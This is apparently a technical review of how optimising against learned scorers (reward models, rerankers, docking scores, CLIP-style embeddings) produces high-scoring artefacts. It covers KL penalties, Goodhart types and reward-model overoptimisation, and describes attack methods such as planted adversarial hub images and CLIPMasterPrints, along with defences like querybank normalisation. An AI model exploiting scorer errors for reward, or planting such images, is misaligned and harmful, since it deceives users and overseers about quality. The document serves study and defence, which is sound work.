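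A thin set can extend in every direction of image space and still have negligible volume, so the ratio doesn't establish Salvatore and colleagues' conclusion that the high-scoring set fills the space almost entirely. White noise scores about 0.25, so hardly any of it can belong to the set. Each search also started from its own random noise, which must account for part of the spread. It is safer to conclude that following the gradient can reach a high-scoring picture from almost any starting point. In their toy model, a set that extends in more dimensions is easier to reach because it lies closer to a random picture. If the set is an ellipsoid, each dimension in which it does not extend adds about 1/6 to the expected squared distance.

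Some of these high scores would be harmless. If a tiny change raises a dog photograph's score for the query "dog", the photograph is overrated but still a good picture of a dog. If the same kind of change gives it a high score for "truck", it is an artefact. Adversarial examples therefore show that scoring errors are easy to reach, but not that maximising the score must produce a worthless picture.

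### What a KL penalty keeps of the prior

In retrieval, the scorer compares only pictures drawn from $P$. A policy trained purely to maximise $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[s(x)]$ starts from $P$, but $P$ does not appear in its objective. The optimal policy therefore puts all its probability on the highest-scoring picture or pictures, however improbable they were under $P$. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that the objective itself creates the pressure to concentrate on a few outcomes, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

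With a KL penalty of weight $b$, the objective $J(\pi)$ is the mean score minus $b$ times the KL divergence from $P$. To find its maximum, define the distribution

$$\pi_b(x) = \frac{P(x)\,e^{s(x)/b}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[e^{s(x)/b}\right],$$

in which $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it into the definition of KL divergence and rearranging gives

$$J(\pi) = b\ln Z - b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b).$$

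The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_b$, so $\pi_b$ is the unique optimum.

When $b$ is large, $e^{s(x)/b}$ is close to 1 for every picture and the optimum is nearly $P$. As $b$ approaches zero, the exponential outweighs any difference in $P$, and the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring pictures that $P$ can produce at all. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula for a finite set of options and infers that the penalty prevents collapse, because every option that the reference distribution allows keeps a non-zero probability. This is correct, but the guarantee is weak because that probability can be as small as one in a trillion.

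The formula also applies to training without a penalty. In idealised policy training, each update multiplies every picture's probability by $e^{\eta s(x)}$ and rescales. After $k$ updates the policy is $\pi_b$ with $b = 1/(k\eta)$, so stopping early is equivalent to applying a penalty, and training indefinitely takes $b$ to zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* likewise describes the measured effect of its KL penalty as similar to early stopping.

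If value and error are independent and normally distributed, the optimum raises the average true value by $\mathrm{Var}(V)/b$, where $\mathrm{Var}(V)$ is the variance of true value under $P$, so a weaker penalty always gives better pictures on average. If the scores are heavy-tailed under $P$, $Z$ is infinite for every $b$ and the penalised objective has no maximum. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues' finding that heavy tails let a policy raise its average score with almost no increase in KL divergence. In the next example, one rare kind of picture that the scorer gets badly wrong is enough to cause trouble, even without heavy tails or random noise.

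### An example with three kinds of picture

Suppose that $P$ produces excellent pictures with probability 0.01, artefacts with probability one in a billion, and ordinary pictures the rest of the time. The score and the value are both 1 for an ordinary picture and both 2 for an excellent one. An artefact has a score of 6 and a value of 0, so the score is wrong for only one picture in a billion.

At $b = 0.25$, the unscaled weights relative to an ordinary score are 0.99 for ordinary pictures, $0.01 \times e^{4} \approx 0.546$ for excellent ones and $10^{-9} \times e^{20} \approx 0.485$ for artefacts. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the shares in the table. The same calculation gives the other rows.

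| Procedure | Ordinary | Excellent | Artefacts | Mean score | Mean value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, $b = 1$ | 97.3% | 2.7% | about 0% | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.01 |
| Penalty, $b = 0.3$ | 76.9% | 21.8% | 1.3% | 1.28 | 1.20 | 0.7 |
| Penalty, $b = 0.25$ | 49.0% | 27.0% | 24.0% | 2.47 | 1.03 | 5.2 |
| Penalty, $b = 0.2$ | 1.3% | 2.0% | 96.7% | 5.85 | 0.05 | 20.0 |
| Best of 1,000 | about 0% | about 100% | about 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.6 |

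As the penalty weakens, the mean value rises a little and then collapses, while the mean score keeps rising, so someone who watched only the score would mistake the collapse for an improvement. No choice of $b$ gives a mean value above about 1.21. Best-of-1,000 from the same $P$ returns an excellent picture more than 99.99% of the time, because a thousand draws almost always include an excellent picture and almost never include an artefact.

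The policy's greater distance from $P$ doesn't fully explain the difference. If we choose $b$ so that the policy is also 4.6 nats away, artefacts make up about 21% of its output and its mean value is 1.06. Its mean score is 2.33, compared with 2.00 for best-of-1,000, but its output is worse for the user. The penalised optimum has the highest mean score of any distribution at its KL distance, and here reaching that maximum requires producing artefacts some of the time.

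Rarity offers much less protection against this optimum than against best-of-N. If artefacts have total probability $\varepsilon$ and outscore ordinary pictures by $\Delta$, they become about as common as ordinary pictures when

$$b \approx \frac{\Delta}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

In the example this happens at $b \approx 0.24$. If the artefacts were a thousand times rarer, it would happen at about 0.18. The same change would make best-of-1,000 a thousand times less likely to return an artefact.

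A bounded score restores some protection, because no picture's probability can grow by more than a factor of $e^{(s_{\max}-\bar{s})/b}$, where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score and $\bar{s}$ is the average score under $P$. This factor plays the same role as $N$ in best-of-N, but it can easily become enormous. If the highest possible score is 5 points above the average and $b = 0.2$, the factor is about 72 billion.

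### Where the argument can fail

Optimisation fails in this way only if some artefacts outscore the best good pictures. If the artefacts in the example scored 1.9 instead of 6, lowering $b$ to zero would produce only excellent pictures. The argument therefore depends on which images score highest, and that is an empirical question. The most direct tests are experiments that maximise a score over the pixels themselves.

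Better training can reduce the errors. In adversarial training, developers attack a classifier as it learns and teach it to label the attacked pictures correctly. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 classifiers of small pictures. For a standard classifier, the set of pictures it confidently put in one class had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the most robust classifiers the ratio was about 250, still far above the figure of about 10 for natural pictures. Samples from these sets were recognisable to a human only for a few classes in the most robust classifiers. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a more hopeful result from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, in which attacks on robust classifiers also changed what people reported seeing. These attacks changed pictures by 30 on a scale where two photographs typically differ by 130, and random changes of the same size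 had no effect on people.

Another possible defence is to estimate how probable each picture is under natural data and distrust the improbable ones. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) cites a test on handwritten digits that supports this, in which a threshold on estimated density detected attacks. It also cites work proposing that adversarial examples can lie in high-density regions, where such a threshold would miss them.

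Even if high-scoring artefacts exist, the search may never reach them. The formula for $\pi_b$ describes the best policy, but training may not find it, because policy training learns only from the outputs it samples. If the initial policy produces artefacts once in a billion samples and no other picture resembles them, 10 million samples from it have about a 1% chance of including one. Until one appears, training does not favour artefacts in particular. A real policy trained on the three kinds of picture would probably settle on excellent ones, much like best-of-1,000. The outcome changes if a path of slightly overrated pictures leads to the artefacts, because each step makes the next more likely to be sampled. Gradient ascent over pixels can reach artefacts without sampling one first, provided the score slopes upwards towards them. The relevant evidence comes from comparing best-of-N with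 a trained policy on the same reward model.

The generator may also retain the prior even when the objective has no term for it. If developers freeze a generator and search only over its inputs, every candidate is an image it can produce, just as Kindermans and Staats's restricted search could produce only real curves. How much this helps depends on how well the generator learned what natural pictures look like and whether unusual inputs can make it produce strange ones. If training changes the generator's parameters instead, each update can weaken the prior. Experiments that train image generators against a score show how quickly this happens.

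### An optimiser and an adversary

Gradient search for high scores and gradient search for adversarial examples use nearly the same calculation but have different goals. An optimiser searches for the highest $s(x)$, whatever the value of $v(x)$, while an attacker searches for a high $s(x)$ where $v(x)$ is low. If we added a superb picture with a score of 7 to the example, the optimiser would choose it over any artefact, but the attacker would still choose the artefact. Because an attack can succeed where optimisation would not fail, successful attacks are only limited evidence that optimisation will fail.

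*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) draws a similar distinction. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals causes that relationship to break down. The other two types are regressional, in which selection favours noise, and causal, in which intervening on the measure breaks its connection to the goal.

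They divide the extremal type into model insufficiency and change of regime. In model insufficiency, the measure was a good approximation over the observed range but gets worse outside it, as when someone fits a straight line to the nearly straight part of a curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of a reward model that has learned to favour long answers because longer answers were always better in its training data. In a change of regime, the relationship itself is different beyond some point, so even a perfect fit to the observed range would fail. *Embedded Agency* (2019) emphasises that extremal failures can be abrupt. Typical outputs avoid them, but the system may behave very differently, with little warning, once optimisation goes beyond typical outputs.

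Garrabrant's earlier essay *Goodhart Taxonomy* shows that sampling alone can produce an extremal failure. In its example, score and value are positively correlated normal variables, restricted to a large circle around the average. As more samples are drawn, the best-scoring sample at first improves in both score and value. Eventually the samples include points near the edge of the circle, where the highest-scoring point has only average value. The correlation no longer matters there because the edge determines which point scores highest.

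Garrabrant suggests choosing an option with a high score, but not so high that it comes from a very different domain. One such method, quantilization, picks at random from the top fraction of the reference distribution. In the three-picture example, a random choice from the top 1% almost always gives an excellent picture, and gives an artefact once in 10 million draws.

This protection depends on artefacts being rare in the reference distribution, and an adversary can change that by uploading misleading pictures. Garrabrant suggests keeping the measure secret from adversaries who are not superintelligent, but secrecy would make no difference to an optimiser that already uses the score for training. He adds that extremal failures can occur without an adversary, but that an adversary can exploit them because a few extreme cases are easier to manipulate than all cases.

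It is less clear which type of failure applies to a trained policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the decline in its experiments mainly to the extremal type. It does not expect adversarial effects because its models were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and it warns that its trends may break down for more capable models. But Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial type includes the "non-causal cobra effect", named after a bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. In this case, an agent is given an incentive to score well on a measure, and the agent's own selection produces an extremal failure. That is a fair description of reinforcement learning against a reward model, even if the policy has no other goal. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objected that the adversarial type is defined by agents while the extremal type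 is defined statistically, though its author later largely accepted this.

The distinction between an optimiser and an adversary matters most when developers check the results with a second scorer. If the two scorers' errors are independent, an optimiser that uses only the first will usually produce artefacts that the second rates poorly. An adversary who knows about both will look for images that both score too highly.

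## Evidence from retrieval systems: larger collections and planted items

Learned scorers work well on moderately sized collections that nobody has tampered with. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) searched 5,000 COCO photographs using 25,000 captions, five per photograph. Their main scorer was ImageBind, which embeds pictures, text and sound in one space, much as CLIP does for pictures and text. It ranked the right photograph first for 48.4% of the captions and in the top ten for 81.0%, compared with 0.02% and 0.2% for random guessing.

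This collection was small, and nobody had made any of the photographs to score well. Experiments on text search and drug discovery tested scorers on many more candidates. Zhang and colleagues kept the collection small and added one image made to score well.

### Scoring more documents in text search

Text search engines often use rerankers too. A fast retriever first picks the $K$ documents that best match the query, usually by comparing stored embeddings. A slower reranker then takes each of these documents together with the query and gives it a new score. Because the reranker processes both texts together, engineers generally expect it to be more accurate than the retriever, and results to improve as $K$ rises.

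*Drowning in Documents* (Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues, 2025) tested these expectations with three retrievers and four rerankers. One retriever, BM25, matches words, and the other two are commercial embedding models. The eight datasets included scientific claims, questions about company filings and queries about technical manuals. Each collection contained at most 10,000 irrelevant documents, and $K$ went up to 5,000, whereas earlier tests typically stopped at 100 or 1,000. The measure was recall at 10, the share of relevant documents ranked in the top ten. Legal restrictions ruled out one reranker on the three business datasets, which left 87 combinations of dataset, retriever and reranker.

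Reranking improved recall for at least one value of $K$ in 75 of the 87 combinations. The largest $K$ gave the best result in only 6. In 44 combinations, reranking helped at some smaller $K$ but was worse than not reranking at the largest $K$. The 2024 version of *Drowning in Documents* puts the turning point at roughly 100 documents. It also describes a case in which one reranker did better than another at $K = 50$ but worse at $K = 500$, so a test at one size may not identify the better scorer at another.

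Some decline was inevitable. These rerankers score each document on its own, so adding a candidate can never move an existing document up the list. Once $K$ is large enough to include all the relevant documents, every further candidate is irrelevant and can only push relevant ones down. In best-of-N sampling, however, the expected proportion of good candidates stays the same as $N$ grows. This difference weakens the decline as evidence about best-of-N. But adding irrelevant documents doesn't explain why the rerankers so often ended up worse than the retrievers, or why they chose such strange documents.

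Jacob and colleagues call the strangest errors phantom hits, documents that score highly despite having no apparent connection with the query. For a claim about how a compound binds to an ion channel, one reranker placed a trial of exercise and protein supplements for older people third and the right paper 35th. The retriever had ranked the trial 3,646th and the right paper first. For a claim about children in Gabon, another reranker placed a description of a combined sink and dishwasher fourth. This document looks like a data error, because its title is about a mouse model of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

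They found these examples by searching queries for which recall was lower at $K = 5{,}000$ than at $K = 100$, so the examples illustrate the errors but don't show how common they are. After reading through the results, they also ruled out the possibility that the rerankers had found relevant documents that nobody had labelled.

The size of the collection can't be the whole explanation, because the embedding models often did better than the rerankers when both ranked the full collection. Jacob and colleagues suspect that the training data also matters. An embedding model can compare each training query with thousands of irrelevant documents with little computation, while a reranker has to process every pair separately. In one published example, the embedding model trained with 16,384 random irrelevant documents at a time and the reranker with only 4. Jacob and colleagues also think rerankers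 learn mostly from wrong documents that a retriever had already selected as plausible. In the 2024 version, the rerankers seemed to handle plausible wrong documents better than random ones on one dataset, which is tentative support for this explanation.

If they are right, raising $K$ gave the reranker more chances to make a mistake and also introduced a kind of document that it had rarely seen in training. At small $K$ the retriever acts as a second scorer, because a document can reach the top only if both models rate it highly, but this check is nearly gone at large $K$. Jacob and colleagues compare the result to best-of-N sampling with a large $N$. The comparison is fair for selection, but best-of-N doesn't shift towards unfamiliar candidates as $N$ grows.

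A different kind of reranker did not show the decline. Jacob and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to sort the documents in overlapping groups of 20, starting at the bottom of the retriever's list and moving up ten places at a time. Recall kept improving up to $K = 1{,}000$, the largest value they tried with this method, though they used only one retriever. The sorting procedure may partly explain this. To reach the top ten, the last document in a list of 1,000 must finish in the top half of 99 groups in a row, so a single mistaken judgement can't move it there. The procedure also kept the retriever's order whenever the language model gave an unusable answer, which happened mostly when the model found nothing relevant in the group.

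It isn't clear that language models are better rerankers in general. MongoDB (2025) reports that its specialised reranker is up to 15% more accurate than leading language models, but it was testing its own product. Reading many documents together can also cause problems. In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), the benefit of reranking levelled off or reversed beyond about 30 documents on one set of questions and 40 on another. The paper suggests that the input had become too long for the reranker, which is a different problem from selecting overrated documents.

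### Growing libraries of molecules

Drug discovery provides a much larger test, in which the number of candidates can grow while their distribution stays the same. In virtual screening, docking software estimates how well each molecule in a library would fit a target protein, and chemists then make and test some of the high scorers. The score comes from an approximate physical formula rather than a trained network, but like a learned scorer, it stands in for a measurement that would be too expensive to make for every molecule.

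Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, docked 344 million, 1.4 billion and 1.7 billion molecules against three receptors. For each receptor, they then drew random subsets of increasing size, starting at 100,000 molecules, and repeated each draw 30 times. Random drawing kept the mix of molecules the same, so any change in the results came from the number of candidates.

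The scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved steadily with each tenfold increase in library size, and the single best score improved faster. Lyu and colleagues inspected the molecules at the very top and found that their high rankings came from errors in the scoring, not from an unusually good fit to the receptors. Some were in strained shapes, and others had wrong electric charges or a misplaced hydrogen atom. For one receptor, more than 98% of the top 100 molecules from a screen of 1.3 billion had misplaced hydrogen atoms. Beyond the top 100,000 molecules, less than 0.01% of the library, the artefacts had almost disappeared.

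The bound $Ne$ predicts this pattern. Lyu and colleagues give an example in which one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact that outscores all genuine candidates. A library of a million molecules contains about 10 of these artefacts, which would take up a tenth of the top 100. A library of a billion contains about 10,000, which would fill the top 100.

Lyu and colleagues distinguish these artefacts from molecules that the formula overrates by an ordinary amount, which are spread throughout the ranking. The artefacts are rare and vary from one receptor to another, so it is difficult to fix the formula for each one. The control tests that chemists usually run before a large screen are too small to reveal them.

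They propose testing molecules from a range of ranks instead of only the very top. In a simulation, they chose 20 molecules from the top 100, 20 from ranks 101 to 1,000, and so on down to rank 1,000,000. For large libraries, this cut the share of artefacts from 100% to between 25% and 50%. Including lower-ranked molecules sacrifices little here because hundreds of thousands may have scores high enough to suggest that they would bind. Quantilization, which picks at random from the top fraction, relies on the same idea. This approach is harder to use in image search, because users expect the best matches first and a narrow request may have only a few good answers.

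Large libraries were still useful despite the artefacts. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares a screen of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million. The larger screen had about 200 times as many high-scoring molecules, and laboratory tests found more potent compounds among its top candidates. But the chemists tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library, too few for a firm comparison.

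The share of artefacts also varies greatly between targets. According to *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, more than 96% of the 727 top scorers in a screen of 1.7 billion molecules against a bacterial enzyme belonged to the chemical class that includes most known inhibitors. Fewer than 30 molecules fell outside that class, and most of them were scoring artefacts. Some molecules within the class may also have been overrated, so this count may be too low. Even so, the contrast with the 98% for Lyu and colleagues' receptor shows that library size alone doesn't determine how badly a search fails.

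The virtual-screening study also has some bearing on the natural-data prior. Lyu and colleagues measured how closely library molecules resemble drugs, natural products and the molecules of living cells. Among 3.5 million molecules that suppliers had in stock, 0.42% were nearly identical to one of these. Among about 3 billion that suppliers could make to order, the share was 19,000 times smaller, at 0.000022%, or roughly 700 molecules. Chemists had often attributed the success of earlier screens to the libraries' resemblance to molecules that proteins evolved to recognise, so one might have expected this fall to make screening less successful.

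Moving away from natural molecules doesn't seem to have caused the failures at the top of the ranking. In five screening campaigns, the molecules that worked in laboratory tests resembled natural ones about as little as the full set that chemists had chosen for testing. This evidence has limited relevance to learned scorers, because a physical formula doesn't depend on natural examples the way a trained network does. The new libraries are also restricted to molecules that suppliers expect to be able to make.

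### Natural hubs and a planted image

In both kinds of search, the added candidates existed for reasons unrelated to the score. Zhang and colleagues instead added a single picture designed with the score in mind. They were studying hubs, items whose embeddings lie close to many unrelated queries. Hubs occur naturally in high-dimensional embedding spaces, where items in central, crowded regions tend to be fairly close to many others.

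Natural hubs reduced accuracy only slightly in the collection of 5,000 photographs. The worst one ranked first for 102 of the 25,000 captions, whereas a perfect scorer would have ranked each photograph first for only its own five. Correcting for hubs raised the share of captions for which the right photograph came first only from 48.4% to 49.9%.

Zhang and colleagues then used ImageBind's gradients to alter an ordinary photograph so that its embedding moved towards the average embedding of 100 randomly chosen captions. They changed each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. When they added the altered photograph to the collection, it ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions, 207 times as many as the worst natural hub. Across 100 photographs altered this way, the average was 85.1% of captions. They used only 100 captions, 0.4% of the total, to make each image, so almost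 all the captions it ranked first for were ones they had not used.

The right photograph now came first for only 10.9% of captions, but it was still in the top ten for 79.8%, compared with 81.0% before. The added image pushed the photographs below it down by one place. A person looking at ten results could skip it, but a system that uses only the top result, as best-of-N does, would return the wrong picture nearly nine times out of ten.

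The embedding geometry explains how one image can match so many captions. Zhang and colleagues measured the following average cosine similarities in ImageBind.

| Items compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| A random photograph and all captions | 0.014 |
| A random caption and all other captions | 0.219 |
| A random photograph and all other photographs | 0.292 |
| A photograph and its own caption | 0.311 |
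| The altered photograph and all captions | 0.392 |
| The centre of the captions and all captions | 0.454 |

Photographs and captions occupy different regions of the space. A typical photograph is almost at right angles to a typical caption, so a photograph can rank first for its own caption with a similarity of only about 0.311. The altered photograph's similarity to the average caption, including captions unrelated to it, is higher than that.

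The captions' centre scores so well because the captions are all somewhat similar to one another. Let $q_1,\dots,q_n$ be the caption embeddings, each scaled to length 1, and let $c$ be their mean. The average similarity between the captions and the direction of $c$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i q_i\cdot\frac{c}{\|c\|} = \frac{c\cdot c}{\|c\|} = \|c\|.$$

The square of $\|c\|$ is the average similarity over all pairs of captions, about 0.219, so $\|c\|$ should be about $\sqrt{0.219}$, or 0.47. The measured value was 0.454. A picture whose embedding pointed exactly at the centre would therefore have a higher average similarity to the captions than a real photograph has to its own caption. Dividing 0.392 by 0.454 gives the altered photograph's cosine similarity to the centre, about 0.86, which puts its embedding roughly 30 degrees away from the centre.

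These are averages, but for each caption the altered photograph has to beat the best of 5,000 photographs, so it does not always come first. It probably loses mostly on captions that are far from the centre or have an unusually good match in the collection.

The same geometry explains why the attack works less well when the query is also a picture. In a test with 5,724 bird photographs as queries and a collection of 200, ImageBind ranked the altered photograph first for only 5.5% of queries, although it was in the top ten for 87.7%. Photographs are already fairly similar to one another, so an altered photograph in the middle of them has less of an advantage over a photograph of the right bird. The attack was much more successful against caption queries with all four models. On average, an altered photograph came first for between 62.0% of captions with AudioCLIP, a version of CLIP that also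 handles sound, and 97.6% with a CLIP model that uses an older type of image network, ResNet-50.

The failed search used the same scorer, queries and 5,000 original photographs as the ordinary one. The altered photograph looked much like its original, so its true value for each caption was practically unchanged. Almost all of its rise in the ranking must therefore have been scoring error. One item made for the score was enough to produce the failure, without a larger collection or a general shift in the kind of pictures it contained.

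Zhang and colleagues intended the ranking to fail, and like any attack, their experiment is only limited evidence about ordinary optimisation. They aimed at the middle of many unrelated captions, and no picture could match all of them well. They also limited the pixel changes, which prevented the photograph from becoming a better match for any caption. A search for the highest-scoring picture of a dog on a beach has a single caption and no such limit, so it might raise the score partly by making the picture match the caption better.

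They also had full access to the scorer. When they could see only the model's output and were limited to 100,000 queries, the resulting images ranked first for 0.7% to 5.0% of captions, depending on the model. This version is closer to reinforcement learning in that respect, since reinforcement learning also often uses only scores. But a policy in training can use many more scores and isn't limited to small changes to one photograph.

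### Unseen models and defences

An attacker without access to the exact scorer can use similar models instead. Zhang and colleagues made images using three of their four models and tested them on the fourth. The images ranked first for 76.9% of captions when tested on ImageBind and 76.2% when tested on OpenCLIP-ViT, an open version of CLIP. These two models share the core of their image encoder, and each was tested on images made partly with the other. The remaining two models had no such similar model among the four, and their figures were 0.2% and 0.1%.

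They also tried image-to-image search in an application from Pinecone, which sells vector databases that store embeddings for fast search. They did not know exactly which version of CLIP the application used. Their altered photograph ranked first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five for 31.7%.

The altered photographs therefore exploited errors that were mostly specific to one family of models. A second scorer with an unrelated architecture would probably have rejected most of these images, while a closely related one would have given little protection. Zhang and colleagues point out that many deployed systems rely on a small number of encoders, so an attacker may be able to guess which kind a system uses.

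An attacker doesn't need to know users' exact queries, but knowing them helps. In an experiment on ImageBind, Zhang and colleagues used captions from other datasets to make images, then tested the images on COCO captions. Images made with video captions ranked first for 35.8% of queries, compared with 10.6% for those made with captions of sound recordings and 4.8% for those made with descriptions of birds.

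One possible defence is to compress, blur or otherwise transform every picture before embedding it, which may destroy the small changes. These transformations also make ordinary search worse. Across the models, they reduced the share of captions for which the right photograph came first by an average of 14.1%. With ImageBind, images designed to withstand the transformations still ranked first for 24.6% of captions.

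A better defence is querybank normalisation, which other researchers had developed for natural hubs. It compares each picture in advance with a large set of typical queries, then lowers the score of any picture that matches too many of them. With this correction, the altered photograph ranked first for none of the captions, down from 85.1%, and stayed in the top ten for 12.2%. With a version of the method that needs less computation, it ranked first for 3.3% and stayed in the top ten for 45.2%.

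Normalisation works much less well against an image made for one subject. Zhang and colleagues divided the 25,000 captions into 1,000 groups with similar meanings and made each image to match one group. Normalisation reduced the share of all captions for which these images ranked first from 8.6% to 0.1%, but within their own group the share fell only from 100% to 95.3%. The defence detects images that match too many kinds of query, so it cannot easily distinguish an image that ranks first only for captions about mountain hiking from a good photograph of mountain hiking. Removing most of the irrelevant matches may even make the image harder for users to notice.

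The full method also takes a lot of computation to run on a collection that keeps growing. The set of typical queries may need millions or billions of entries, and the system has to repeat the comparison whenever someone adds a picture. If it repeats the comparison only at intervals, it has no protection against a new hub until the next update.

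## Experiments that search for the highest-scoring image

Zhang and colleagues made their hubs by altering photographs within tight limits. Other researchers have dropped those limits and looked for the image with the highest possible score. If a scorer were right about every possible image, the highest-scoring image for "dog" would be an excellent picture of a dog.

### Fooling images and the need for constraints

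In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for the images that two classifiers labelled most confidently. One classified handwritten digits, and the other sorted photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures. In each round, an evolutionary algorithm kept the highest-scoring images and altered them at random. For the digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced unrecognisable images that the classifier labelled as a particular digit with 99.99% confidence.

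For the photograph classifier, the result depended on how the algorithm made images. When it altered individual pixels, it produced static, and the classifier's median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although images for 45 classes reached 99%. When it evolved small networks that draw regular patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, similar to the figure for natural photographs. Many of these patterns had one feature of the class without the rest of the object, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball".

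The pattern-drawing networks could draw recognisable things. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had used the same kind of network to breed images by picking the ones they liked, and both people and the classifier could recognise some of the results. Selecting by the classifier's confidence instead gave mostly unrecognisable images, although Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable ones. Their main explanation is that a classifier learns only to separate the classes, so it can be confident about images far from any photograph. It estimates how probable a label is for a given image, not how probable the image itself is.

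*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used gradient ascent to find out what the parts of a classifier respond to. Without constraints, the search produced high-frequency noise, meaning fine patterns that change from one pixel to the next. The paper places methods on a spectrum from this unconstrained pixel search to image retrieval, which picks the real image with the highest response from a dataset. Between them, from weaker to stronger constraints, are penalties on fine detail, a requirement that the response survive small shifts and rotations, and a learned model of natural images.

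### One image for many captions

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for single images that CLIP would score highly for many unrelated captions. For captions $q_1,\dots,q_n$, they searched for the image $x$ that solves

$$\max_x\ \min_k\ s(q_k,x).$$

Using the lowest score instead of the average meant that an image couldn't succeed by matching a few captions extremely well.

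The experiments used three kinds of search. The first started from random pixels and ran 1,000 steps of gradient ascent. The second used gradients to alter an existing picture, changing each colour value by at most 15 on a scale of 0 to 255. The third was an evolutionary algorithm that needed only CLIP's scores. It searched over the 7,056 input numbers of a decoder, the part of the image generator Stable Diffusion that turns a compressed code into a picture. It ran for 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates each, scoring more than half a million images in total.

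The first set of captions were the titles and artists of ten famous paintings. CLIP scored the real paintings between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own captions. The image from gradient ascent scored at least 0.54 for all ten captions, and the altered picture at least 0.45. The evolved image scored between 0.32 and 0.38, beating nine of the paintings and roughly equalling *Las Meninas*. The gradient-ascent image looks like noise to a person, yet it scored only 0.24 for the caption "Random noise image", which was not one of the targets.

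Freiberger and colleagues then optimised images to score highly for 25 randomly chosen ImageNet classes at once, and compared them with real photographs of each class. The table gives the percentage of real photographs that scored lower than the optimised image when both were scored against the name of the photograph's class. The last two columns concern a defence, described below, that shifts CLIP's embeddings.

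| Search | 25 targeted classes | 975 other classes | Targeted classes, after the shift | Targeted classes, new image made after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on random pixels | 99.9% | 87.3% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Altered picture | 99.8% | 88.6% | 1.9% | 44.6% |
| Evolution with a decoder | 97.9% | 74.0% | 1.3% | 38.6% |

The images scored surprisingly well on the 975 classes they were not made for. Freiberger and colleagues attribute this to related meanings. To test this, they made images for half of the subtypes of "dog", "vegetable", "motor vehicle" and "musical instrument". These images scored only slightly lower on most of the other subtypes. The low score for "Random noise image" suggests that the effect does not extend to every text. But related meanings may not be the full explanation, since 25 random classes have few close relatives among the other 975. The images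 may also lie near the centre of all the captions, as Zhang and colleagues' hubs did. Even an image made for all 1,000 classes scored about as well as most real photographs, or better.

Freiberger and colleagues link the weakness to the modality gap, the separation between picture and text embeddings that also helped the planted hubs. Even photographs that fit their captions score only about 0.3, which leaves room for much higher scores. They reasoned that an image unlike any photograph might get closer to the captions than photographs can. The altered picture fits this account. It still looked much like the original, but the cosine similarity between their embeddings was only 0.29 (an identical copy would give 1). The search worked poorly when they limited the changes to 10 or less.

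### Defences, and whether newer models need them

If the gap is to blame, narrowing it should help. Let $\bar f$ be the average picture embedding and $\bar g$ the average text embedding. Freiberger and colleagues moved all the embeddings towards each other:

$$f'(x) = f(x) - \lambda(\bar f - \bar g), \qquad g'(q) = g(q) + \lambda(\bar f - \bar g).$$

They chose $\lambda = 0.25$, which halves the distance between the two averages, to preserve as much of the model's ordinary accuracy as possible.

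The existing images almost stopped working on the shifted model. But any change to a scorer may spoil images that depend on its exact errors, so making new images against the shifted model is a better test. These still beat between 39% and 63% of the real photographs, down from at least 98%. The gap therefore seems to explain much of the weakness, but not all of it. This may be good enough for retrieval, because an image that beats 63% of the dog photographs will rarely come first in a library with many dogs. The result is less reassuring for optimisation against one caption, which is easier than satisfying 25 at once.

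The other main defence was a separate network that detects altered pictures. It distinguished them from the originals with 99.01% accuracy, but its test images were made by the same procedure as its training images and were not designed to evade it. If the detector were part of the score, optimisation could exploit its errors too.

Retraining the scorer has had mixed results. Freiberger and colleagues trained CLIP to match noise and fooling images to a special label. The original fooling image then scored poorly, but a new one scored about as well as the average real photograph. Nguyen and colleagues retrained a digit classifier on fooling images for 15 rounds, and new fooling images could still be made. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence in fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained classifier also labelled 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images as fooling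 images. It had learned to detect how the images were drawn, which is easier than judging whether they show anything.

Some later image-text models share the original CLIP's weakness. Freiberger and colleagues altered pictures to fool two of them, BLIP and SigLIP, and the results clearly outscored typical real photographs. With a CLIP model that uses an older type of image network, the altered pictures scored about the same as the photographs. BLIP and SigLIP date from 2022 and 2023, so these tests don't show how vulnerable the most recent models are.

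### Why the same score can give noise or a picture

Some images that score highly for similarity to a caption show what it describes, but most look like noise. The similarity score does not distinguish between the two kinds, so the result of a search depends on which high-scoring images it can reach and which it reaches first.

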